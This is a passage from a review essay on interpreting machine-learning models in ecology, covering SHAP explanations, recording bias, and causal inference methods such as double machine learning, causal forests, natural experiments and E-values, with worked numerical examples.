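The source of the labels weakens this argument. No one had visited most of the water bodies, so the researchers relied on an earlier satellite map of water hyacinth. The classifier behind that map had learned from 98 field sites, using climate variables as well as the light reflected by the plants. If it had learned to classify plants in cold places as other species, the new random forest would have linked cold to the absence of water hyacinth, even if the map was wrong. Block cross-validation would not reveal this error, because the same classifier produced the labels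 in every block.

Singh and colleagues did not test for this circularity. They tried to limit the effect of errors in the map by choosing a model with few false positives, but they also used the map to define false positives. A better test would use field sites that were not used to make the map, or a new map based only on reflected light. The conclusion about cold is probably still correct because experiments support it independently, but the less familiar results do not have this support.

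One of these results is an interaction between winter temperature and shrub cover. Dense shrubs within five kilometres of the water increased the predicted suitability where the minimum temperature was between 2.5 and 4 °C, and reduced it at other temperatures. The researchers suggest that shrubs protect the plants from cold within that range, and shade the water or trap nutrients outside it. But shrub cover could also be a proxy for region, and regions differ in how people manage the plant and how much sewage enters the water. The data included neither management history nor direct measurements of nutrients, so the study could not rule out that these regional differences explain the result.

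A biological reason for a SHAP value is often easy to think of. At Roodekoppies Dam, annual rainfall of 474 millimetres, close to the national average, lowered the predicted probability of water hyacinth by only 0.03. Singh and colleagues suggest that low rainfall strands the plants, high rainfall washes them away, or low runoff deprives them of nutrients. They could have explained a positive value just as easily, since rain also brings in nutrients and keeps the dam full.

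### Insect traits and climate

*Trait mediation explains decadal distributional shifts* (Bourhis, Milne and colleagues, 2025) examines why some of 1,252 insect species in Great Britain have spread since 1990 while others have declined. The researchers trained neural networks on 30 environmental variables and 75 traits, such as body size and number of generations per year. On held-out records, the predicted trends in each region were very similar to the observed ones. The researchers found no overall decline across Great Britain, but occupancy, the probability that a species is present, appeared to fall in the north.

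Bourhis and colleagues used SHAP values to estimate how each environmental variable affected each species, then compared species with low, medium and high values of a trait. Higher average temperatures had positive effects on species with many generations a year and mostly negative effects on those with few. Species that can live in many habitats also benefited more from diverse landscapes. Bourhis and colleagues call these patterns trait mediation, but the traits are not mediators in the causal sense. Temperature has different effects on species with different traits, which is closer to VanderWeele's effect modification. Another trait common in species with many generations a year could explain the difference. They partly addressed this by including many other traits and the species' taxonomy in the models.

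The behaviour of the people who record insects could also explain the temperature pattern. The butterfly and moth data come from organised monitoring schemes, but the data for the other seven groups are mostly individual sightings. If a square kilometre had records of any species in a group during a year, the researchers treated the group's unrecorded species as absent. If warm weather brings out both insects and people, a warm year would produce more sightings even if no species had spread. A species with several generations a year may also fly for more of the year, so a warm autumn would add more sightings of it than of a species that flies only in June. This would produce the same interaction between temperature and number of generations.

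Rain poses a similar problem. The study identifies increasing summer rainfall as the most widespread leading cause of falling occupancy, but people may also look for insects less often in wet summers. Bourhis and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how rain affects recorders and insect activity.

The researchers took several steps to address recording bias, such as training each model 20 times on different samples of the records and reporting only patterns that appeared in most of the samples. Resampling shows how much the results depend on particular records, but a bias that affects all the records will be present in every sample. They also predicted occupancy at random locations and found it was lower than at the recorded sites, which suggests that people prefer to look for insects in good habitats. This check doesn't show how the weather affects when people look. One could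 learn more by checking whether the effects of temperature and rain are as strong in the organised schemes as in the individual sightings.

The decline in the north was unexpected, because warming should help southern species spread there. Bourhis and colleagues suggest that the south may have lost its sensitive species before 1990, while the north was still losing them afterwards. They cannot test this because their data begin in 1990.

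#### Projecting the effects of climate on mammals

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Reveals Spatially Divergent Effects of Global Change on Mammals* applies SHAP to distribution models of 1,992 land mammals and projects the effects of 16 environmental variables into the future. It reports that climate extremes have more local but more intense effects than average conditions, and says that the work "enables strong tests of past hypotheses". A projection alone cannot test these hypotheses, because it only applies the fitted function to new conditions. Average and extreme temperatures are also often correlated, so a model could attribute some of the effect of one to the other. A stronger test would be to observe whether mammals disappear from the predicted places after a heatwave.

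### Similar accuracy, different features

An explanation can change when researchers prepare the same data differently, even if the model's accuracy stays about the same. Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues showed this in *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance* (2025), using more than 8,500 samples of human gut bacteria from 24 data sets. They transformed the data in eight ways and trained models on each version to classify people, for example as healthy or ill. One transformation recorded only whether each bacterium was present. The other seven used measures of its abundance, such as its share of the bacteria in the sample or the logarithm of that share.

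With random forests and boosted trees, most transformations led to similar accuracy, whereas the elastic net performed worse with four of the eight. Random forests trained only on which bacteria were present were at least as accurate as those trained on abundance. The researchers compared the 25 bacteria with the largest average SHAP values in each model. The list from the presence data shared only about half its bacteria with the lists from the abundance data. Models trained on abundance tended to rely more on common gut bacteria, while those trained on presence relied more on some rarer ones.

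Three of the abundance transformations produced almost identical lists of features when the researchers used random forests. This agreement is weak evidence that the lists are reliable, because a decision tree splits sites or samples at a threshold and so depends only on the order of a feature's values. Taking logarithms changes the values but not their order, so a tree can make the same splits as before.

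The different lists can be compatible. A bacterium's presence may be informative even if its abundance is not, and many bacteria carry similar information. In a separate Estonian data set, models using only the ten most important bacteria detected recent antibiotic use about as well as models using all of them. When many features can replace each other, several models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, as in a Rashomon set. Karwowska and colleagues therefore advise caution in using such rankings to identify the bacteria linked to a disease.

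Ecologists make similar choices when they remove correlated features before training. When two features had a correlation above 0.8, Forzieri and colleagues dropped the one with lower importance. Singh and colleagues used a limit of 0.7 and chose by hand, favoring features with finer resolution and wider availability. They kept a minimum temperature from an older climate data set partly because it correlated strongly with more recent satellite measurements of cold. The remaining feature also represents the ones removed, so which feature appears in a ranking depends partly on which data were convenient.

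### Finding errors and choosing what to test

Explanations drawn from field observations can still be useful without establishing causes. Ryo and colleagues argue that they can reveal when a model relies on a feature experts consider irrelevant, or when a feature's importance varies implausibly across a map. They illustrate this with LIME, which fits a simple model to the black-box model's predictions around a single case. In their model of elephant distribution, rainfall in the wettest quarter of the year was the most important feature overall, but it was not among the top five at any of three randomly chosen sites. Low rainfall in the dry season made the model less likely to predict elephants at one site, and temperature did so at another. Someone who knew these sites could judge whether those effects were plausible.

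An unexpected explanation does not always mean that the model is wrong. Forzieri and colleagues expected dense forests to suffer more from insects, but their model predicted the opposite. They suggest that dense forests may be healthier and less affected by water shortages. Forest ecologists can investigate whether the result is an error, a confounded association or a discovery.

Errors are easier to find in models that analyse images, because people can often see the right answer for themselves. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, recommend interpretation tools as a standard part of checking such models. For example, a heat map of the image regions that influenced a prediction can reveal that a model recognises birds by the habitat behind them, or has mistaken a patch of ice for a seal. Working with aerial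 photographs of seals and whales, Bent and colleagues used explanations to find false detections caused by backgrounds and shapes, and to decide which images to add before retraining.

Bent and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to an expert, from faithful ones, which show what the model used. A heat map that outlines a whale in a photograph is plausible, but the model may have relied on the texture of the water. Researchers can test this by covering the whale or replacing the water and checking whether the prediction changes. Such a test shows what the model depends on, but it cannot show why a fish is absent from a river, because changing the river's values in a data set alters only the model's input.

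Explanations can also help researchers decide which experiments to do first. *From Prediction to Mechanism* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on plants and their microbes, including a study of 198 soybean varieties under drought. SHAP values in that study highlighted daidzin, a compound made by the plant, and a soil microbe called *Candidatus Nitrosocosmicus*. Testing every compound and microbe would be impractical, so a short list is useful even if some candidates on it turn out to have no effect. Deng and colleagues warn that an explanation of a model is not a biological mechanism, and that researchers still have to change the candidate and measure the result.

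When an experiment is impossible, an explanation can guide further sampling. Forzieri and colleagues had few records of fires in cold, dry regions or of storm damage in cold, wet ones, so new records from those regions would help test their predictions. In Switzerland, the most useful rivers to survey would be those where the threats do not occur together. If fish were also missing above barriers that do not alter the flow, poor connectivity would be a more likely cause. If they were missing mainly where hydropower changes the flow, removing barriers alone would probably not bring them back.

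## Whether prediction can support causal claims

An agency that wants to know what a cull or a new reserve would achieve often has only observational records. Ecologists disagree about whether a model chosen for its predictive accuracy can help answer such a question.

Arif and MacNeil (2022) argue in *Predictive models aren't for causal inference* that prediction cannot support causal claims. They simulated an ecological system in which forestry had an effect of −0.75 on the outcome, then compared models with different features. The model that predicted best estimated the effect at −0.36, less than half its true size. It included a mediator, which removed the part of the effect that passes through it from the estimate, and a collider, which added a non-causal association between forestry and the outcome. When they used the backdoor criterion to choose the features instead, the model recovered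 the true effect of −0.75.

An invented example shows how this kind of error arises. Suppose logging affects beetles and woodpeckers as follows, where elevation and every noise term have a variance of 1:

```
logging     = −elevation + noise
dead wood   = −logging + noise
beetles     = −0.4 × logging + 0.6 × dead wood − 2 × elevation + noise
woodpeckers = beetles − logging + noise
```

One unit of logging directly reduces beetles by 0.4. It also removes one unit of dead wood, which costs another 0.6, so the total effect is −1.0. With plenty of data, linear regressions would give these results:

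| Features in the model | Variance of the prediction error | Estimated effect of logging | AIC for 100 plots, compared with the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 3.36 | 0.0 | +185 |
| Logging and elevation | 1.36 | −1.0 | +96 |
| Logging, elevation and dead wood | 1.00 | −0.4 | +67 |
| Logging, elevation, dead wood and woodpeckers | 0.50 | +0.3 | 0 |

Every added feature improves the predictions, but only the model with just logging and elevation correctly estimates the total effect of logging on beetles. Dead wood is a mediator, so including it leaves only the direct effect. Woodpeckers are a collider, because logging drives them away and beetles attract them. A logged plot with as many woodpeckers as an unlogged one therefore probably has more beetles, so logging appears to help beetles in the most accurate model.

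Akaike's information criterion (AIC) falls as a model fits the data more closely and rises with each extra coefficient, and ecologists often prefer the model with the lowest value. A difference of 10 usually counts as decisive. Here the wrong model's AIC is lower by 96, and with ten times as many plots it would be lower by about 1,000. In *Toward an improved understanding of causation in the ecological sciences*, Addicott, Fenichel and colleagues (2022) warn that such criteria select models for reproducing outcomes, not for representing causal effects accurately.

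The example is an argument against choosing features by predictive accuracy, but it doesn't rule out flexible algorithms. Pichler and Hartig found that boosted trees and neural networks estimated effects fairly well when the features were chosen using a causal diagram.

### Predictions that test a hypothesis

Nichols and Cooch (2025), in *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference*, reply that scientists have always tested causal hypotheses by comparing predictions with observations. They distinguish two uses of predictive models. Researchers can look for relationships between an outcome and the available variables without a causal hypothesis, or they can derive predictions from causal hypotheses and check which predictions come true. Nichols and Cooch defend the second use as a valid way to assess causes.

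This approach works when competing hypotheses make different predictions. The three diagrams of shrubs, soil moisture and earthworms discussed earlier differ only in their predictions about interventions. One predicts that raising shrub cover by one standard deviation would raise earthworm abundance by 0.64, and the other two predict no change.

Suppose an ecologist considers the three diagrams equally likely, plants shrubs and measures an increase of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2. If the errors are normal, this result is about 88 times as likely under the diagram in which shrubs help as under either of the others, so the probability of that diagram rises from 33% to 98%. But the calculation compares only these three diagrams. If digging holes for the shrubs also loosened the soil, the looser soil might explain the whole increase.

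Nichols and Cooch's argument does not justify the usual way of interpreting a black box, in which researchers train a model on every available feature, see which ones matter and then think of an explanation. Because they chose the explanation to fit the result, the result does not test it, but the explanation can still suggest a test. In Singh and colleagues' model of water hyacinth, shrubs near the water raised the predicted suitability of some cold sites, perhaps because they shelter the plants. If they do, cutting the shrubs beside a cold lake should harm the water hyacinth, whereas it should make no difference if shrub cover merely indicates the region.

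Correia and colleagues accept the reply's point that predictions can add to ecological knowledge, particularly when theory supports them, but maintain that predictive performance alone cannot justify a causal claim. A model can also predict accurately for the wrong reasons. In Pichler and Hartig's simulated trial, a random forest with unsuitable features predicted well, probably because two of its errors happened to offset each other.

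### What the data cannot confirm

Causal methods add information that is not in the data, in the form of assumptions about where the data came from. Correia and colleagues explain the three basic ones with ladybirds and aphids, whose numbers may be associated because ladybirds eat aphids or because pesticides kill both:

- Causal sufficiency means that the researcher has measured every common cause, such as pesticide use.
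- The causal Markov condition means that adjusting for the common causes removes any association that they create.
- Faithfulness means that if two variables are still unassociated after the adjustment, neither affects the other.

Faithfulness fails when opposing influences cancel exactly. In the beetle example, logging harms beetles, but logged forests lie at low elevations, where beetles thrive, so logging and beetles are uncorrelated before adjusting for elevation.

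Researchers could not verify these assumptions even with unlimited data. A good fit and accurate predictions do not help, since the beetle model had both and still got the sign wrong. Study designs replace some of the assumptions with others that may be easier to believe. Randomising pesticide use, for example, would remove the need to measure its causes.

Schrodt, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing causal inference in ecology*, recommend that ecologists draw a causal diagram before the analysis, even if their method does not strictly require one. The diagram should include unmeasured variables. Ecologists then choose a method, estimate the effect and check how much the result depends on the assumptions.

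#### Choosing features from a diagram

The simplest way to use a causal diagram is to train an ordinary predictive model on the cause of interest and the variables that the backdoor criterion selects. Schrodt and colleagues give the example of city regulations that reduce night lighting and so affect insects. A model for the total effect of the regulations should leave out lighting, but a model for the effect of lighting should include the regulations if they also affect insects in other ways, such as by limiting pesticides.

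Schrodt and colleagues think that partial dependence and SHAP values deserve more confidence after this kind of selection. The conditions for interpreting partial dependence causally still apply. Arif and MacNeil met those conditions when they recovered −0.75, because they had written the simulation.

Ecologists can check some of a diagram's implications. In the beetle example, elevation should not help predict woodpeckers once logging and beetles are known. If it does, the diagram probably lacks an arrow or a common cause. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because several diagrams can have the same implications.

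#### Double machine learning

Even with the right features, shrinkage can bias an estimated effect. An example shows how double machine learning reduces this bias. Suppose that in a savanna

```
grazing    = rainfall + noise
tree cover = 3 × rainfall − grazing + noise
```

where rainfall and the noise in grazing each have a variance of 1. Grazing lowers tree cover by 1 per unit, but a regression on grazing alone gives +0.5, because wet land has more of both.

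Double machine learning uses rainfall to predict grazing and tree cover, then subtracts each prediction from the observed values. The best predictions are 1 × rainfall for grazing and 2 × rainfall for tree cover. Regressing the leftover tree cover on the leftover grazing gives the correct effect of −1.

The method also tolerates imperfect models. If both predictions were 10% too small, the estimate would be −0.97. Suppose the analyst instead modelled only tree cover, set the effect of rainfall 10% too low, at 2.7 instead of 3, and let grazing account for the rest. The estimate would be −0.85. Double machine learning gives a smaller error because its error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Researchers also calculate the leftovers on data that were not used to train the models, so that overfitting does not distort them. But if nobody had measured rainfall, neither model could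 include it, and the method could not correct the bias.

#### Causal forests

An average effect can hide large differences between places. Causal forests are designed to detect these differences. Suppose valleys have far more biomass than hills, but fencing out herbivores adds an average of 50 grams per square metre in both. On clay soils a fence adds 80 grams, and on sand it adds 20. An ordinary decision tree predicting biomass would first separate valleys from hills. A causal tree would first separate clay from sand, because it chooses splits that make the effect of fencing differ most between the groups. To avoid exaggerating the differences, the algorithm can choose the splits with one part of the data and estimate the effects with another.

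Schrodt and colleagues give two assumptions for causal forests, positivity and no unmeasured confounders. If both hold, the forest shows where fencing has the largest effect, but the differences it finds between soils may be effect modification rather than causal interaction.

Daniel Fink and colleagues (2023) used double machine learning with causal forests to estimate bird trends from eBird, a project in which volunteers submit lists of the birds they see. Changes in where and how long people watch birds could look like changes in bird numbers, so the method adjusts for them by predicting each list's year from features such as its location and the time spent watching. Alison Johnston, Fink and colleagues (2025) later estimated trends for 495 North American species from 2007 to 2021, on a grid of 27-kilometre squares. They found that 75% of the species were declining, but 97% had significant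 increases in some areas and significant decreases in others.

In this application the "treatment" is the passage of time, which nobody can manipulate. The results estimate how bird populations changed, after adjusting for changes in volunteers' behaviour as far as the features allow. To find out why a population fell, ecologists would need a separate analysis with its own confounders.

#### Natural experiments

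Sometimes an event changes a cause in some places and not others, for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. Ecologists can then compare the changes in the two groups:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before).

A before-after-control-impact design, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. This removes the influence of lasting differences between the groups, even unmeasured ones. The main assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Similar trends before the event support this assumption but cannot prove it.

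The economist Eyal Frank (2024) applied this approach to white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease that has killed large numbers of North American bats. Bats eat crop pests, so Frank compared counties that the disease had reached with counties that it had not. After the disease arrived, farmers used about 31% more insecticide, and infant mortality rose by about 8%. The comparison addresses the effect of losing bats, but attributing the additional infant deaths to insecticide also requires the assumption that losing bats did not harm infants in any other way, for example by reducing farm incomes.

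Researchers can use ordinary variation over time in a similar way. *Causal inference with observational data* (Byrnes and Dee, 2025) uses the effect of warming on snails to show how mixed models, which are common in ecology, can mislead when a confounder is missing. These models typically treat differences between sites as random and unrelated to the cause. Suppose a cool site has 60 snails at 10 °C and 58 at 11 °C, while a warm site with more food has 80 at 15 °C and 78 at 16 °C. Within each site, one degree of warming reduces the count by two snails. A regression that ignores the sites would estimate an increase of almost four snails per degree. A mixed model combines comparisons within and between sites, so food can still bias its estimate.

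A fixed-effects model avoids this by comparing each site only with itself over time. It removes the influence of anything that stays constant at a site, but not the influence of a food shortage that coincides with warm years. Dee, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) used this type of model on plots in 43 grasslands in 11 countries. They estimated that a 10% increase in the number of plant species lowered productivity by 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 4.1%. Many experiments had found that more species raise productivity. The team attributes part of the difference to rare and non-native species, which are more common in real grasslands than in experiments.

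Other natural experiments rely on a sharp boundary. Ecologists can compare land just inside and just outside the edge of a wildfire if the fire stopped there more or less by chance. If it stopped at a river, the two sides may have differed before the fire. The comparison also provides little evidence about places far from the edge.

An instrumental variable changes the cause and affects the outcome in no other way. For example, if distance from a port affects how many fishing boats visit a reef, distance is a useful instrument for the effect of fishing only if distant reefs do not also have cleaner water. Schrodt and colleagues note that ecologists rarely use instruments because good ones are hard to find.

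For questions about climate, *A causal inference framework for climate change attribution* (Dudney et al., 2025) adds a simulation of what would have happened if the climate had not changed, and demonstrates the approach with pinyon pines in North America. Such a simulation uses the estimated effect of climate, so a confounder that biased the estimate would also bias the simulated history.

#### Targeted manipulation

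Interest in these observational methods has led some ecologists to overlook experiments. *The Desperation of Causal Inference in Ecology* (Lizzie 2025) describes a student who, when asked whether causal inference involved experiments at all, said no. That answer conflicts with current guidance from Correia and colleagues, whose list of designs begins with randomised trials and factorial experiments.

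Random assignment removes confounding on average, though the groups in a small experiment can still differ by chance. A black-box model can help researchers choose what to manipulate, as it did when Emmenegger and colleagues tested bacteria that protect plants.

Experiments also rely on assumptions. The manipulation must not affect the outcome by an unintended route, as a fence would if birds perched on it and dropped seeds. Treating one plot must also not affect another. For example, if animals kept out of fenced plots moved to unfenced ones, the difference between the plots would exaggerate the effect of the fences. Correia and colleagues also warn that missing data can bias the result, for example if plots with many dead plants drop out of the study.

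An experiment's result may be reliable for its own plots but not apply elsewhere. Siegel and Dee note that causal designs generally favour internal validity (getting the effect right for the cases studied) over generalisability. The experiments and the observational study that disagree about grassland productivity could therefore both be correct for the plants they examined.

### Adding causes to SHAP

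Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to build causal information into the interpretation tool itself. Their method has four stages:

1. The PC algorithm infers a causal diagram from the data. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes connections where tests find no association after adjustment for other variables, and gives a direction to as many of the remaining links as it can.
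2. Another algorithm, IDA, estimates how strongly each cause affects its outcome. Because the data may fit several diagrams, it calculates an effect for each one.
3. The method calculates values as SHAP does, but follows the diagram when it fills in unknown features. In the forest example, it would draw lower values of dead wood for a heavily logged plot.
4. It multiplies each feature's value by that feature's share of the total estimated causal effect, then rescales the values so that they add up to the prediction's difference from the average.

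Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee. Coffee has no effect on cancer. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95, more than half of the 3.24 it gave smoking. Causal SHAP gave coffee 0. In a simulation of heart disease, where sleep acts through body weight, the reference value for sleep was 3.64. Causal SHAP gave 2.24, and standard SHAP gave 0.32. The PC algorithm had recovered the correct diagram in both simulations, so these tests do not show how Causal SHAP performs when the diagram is wrong.

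The evidence from real data is weaker. Ng and colleagues used two medical data sets and added features to a model in order of importance, checking how well it predicted at each step. Causal SHAP had the highest AUC on both, but the margins (0.8594 against 0.8589, and 0.6271 against 0.6263) were much smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.02. The test also can't distinguish causes from other features that predict well.

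#### Problems with the formula

The final stage of Causal SHAP can count the strength of each cause twice, once in the model's response and once in the weight. Suppose a model correctly predicts an outcome as 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent causes, and both are one unit above average. The features contribute 2 and 1, and ordinary SHAP assigns them these values. Causal SHAP multiplies the contributions by the features' shares of the causal effect, 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 1.33 and 0.33. It then rescales them to add up to 3, which gives 2.4 and 0.6.

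The rescaling can also fail completely. If x₁ is one unit above average and x₂ is four units below, the contributions are 2 and −4. The weighted values are 1.33 and −1.33, which sum to zero, so no rescaling can bring their total to the required −2.

If the model uses coffee to predict cancer, someone looking for errors in the model needs to know that, but causal SHAP would hide it by giving coffee a value of 0. Ecologists would do better to use ordinary SHAP to check what the model uses and a causal design to estimate effects.

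#### Dependence on the discovered diagram

Causal SHAP is also limited by what causal discovery can establish. The PC algorithm cannot distinguish between the three earthworm diagrams, and averaging the effect of shrubs across them gives 0.21, which is wrong whichever diagram is true. Causal SHAP averages the strengths of individual arrows before combining them, but this does not solve the problem.

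The method assumes that no hidden variable affects the data, which is seldom plausible in field ecology. If nobody had measured soil moisture, the algorithm could draw an arrow from moss to plant growth, and Causal SHAP would then present moss as a cause. Ng and colleagues suggest replacing the PC algorithm with one that allows for hidden variables. Such an algorithm can leave more arrows undecided, so the calculation would need to show that uncertainty.

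Correia and colleagues see causal discovery mainly as a way to guide later studies when little is known about a system. A causal diagram found this way could show an ecologist which links to investigate. Causal SHAP calculates its values from such a diagram, and they may look much more certain than the diagram is.

### When experts disagree about the diagram

Experts do not always agree on a diagram either. In *Practical guidance for more open, transparent and robust causal claims in ecology*, Dee, Kimmel and colleagues show how two experts could draw different diagrams relating drought, soil moisture and plant production.

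Adjusting for a variable can change the estimated effect considerably. Suppose plots in drought areas produce 30 grams less biomass per square metre than non-drought plots, but only 5 grams less than non-drought plots with the same soil moisture. If drought dries the soil, moisture is a mediator, and the total effect of drought is −30. If the drought areas already had soils that hold little water, moisture is a confounder, and the effect is −5. Both could be true, and then neither figure would be correct.

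Schrodt and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under a range of plausible assumptions. If every plausible diagram gives a similar effect, the dispute matters little. If the results differ as much as −30 and −5, the researchers should report both and look for data that would distinguish between them. They could measure soil moisture before the drought as well as during it. Adjusting only for the earlier measurement would remove the influence of soils that were already dry, while keeping the part of the drought's effect that comes from drying the soil.

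Grace and colleagues argue that researchers should assess what they already know about mechanisms before beginning a causal investigation. In this case, soil scientists could estimate how quickly each soil dries without rain, which would help the ecologists judge how much of the difference in moisture the drought could have produced.

### When a confounder is unmeasured

Even when researchers agree on a causal diagram, it may include a confounder that nobody measured. They can look for its influence with a placebo test, which estimates an effect that cannot exist. For example, grazing that began this year cannot have changed last year's tree growth. If the model estimates that it did, the grazed and ungrazed plots probably differed before grazing began. Finding no such effect is reassuring, but the test would miss a confounder that appeared only this year.

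Another approach is to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. Schrodt and colleagues recommend the E-value, a measure by VanderWeele and Ding. For a risk ratio RR greater than 1, it is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)].

Suppose lakes with boat ramps are twice as likely to contain an invasive plant as otherwise similar lakes without ramps. The E-value for this result is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. This means that a hidden confounder equally strongly associated with ramps and with the plant could explain the whole result only if both associations had a risk ratio of at least 3.4, after adjustment for the measured confounders. Ecologists must judge whether anything, such as the number of visitors, could be that strongly associated with both. A weaker confounder could still account for part of the result. The E-value applies to a single effect estimate, so it cannot correct a whole ranking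 of features for confounding.

Without assuming anything about confounding, researchers can calculate the range of effects consistent with the data. Suppose half of all sites are protected, and a species survives at 80% of these and 50% of the others. If every site were protected, the species would still survive at the protected sites where it survives now, which are 40% of all sites. It could survive at anywhere from none to all of the currently unprotected half, so its overall survival would be between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, survival would be between 25% and 75% if no site were protected. The effect of protection on survival therefore lies between −35 and +65 percentage points, whereas a simple comparison of the two groups suggests +30. Assuming that protection never causes the species to disappear raises the lower limit to 0, but surveying more sites would not narrow the range.
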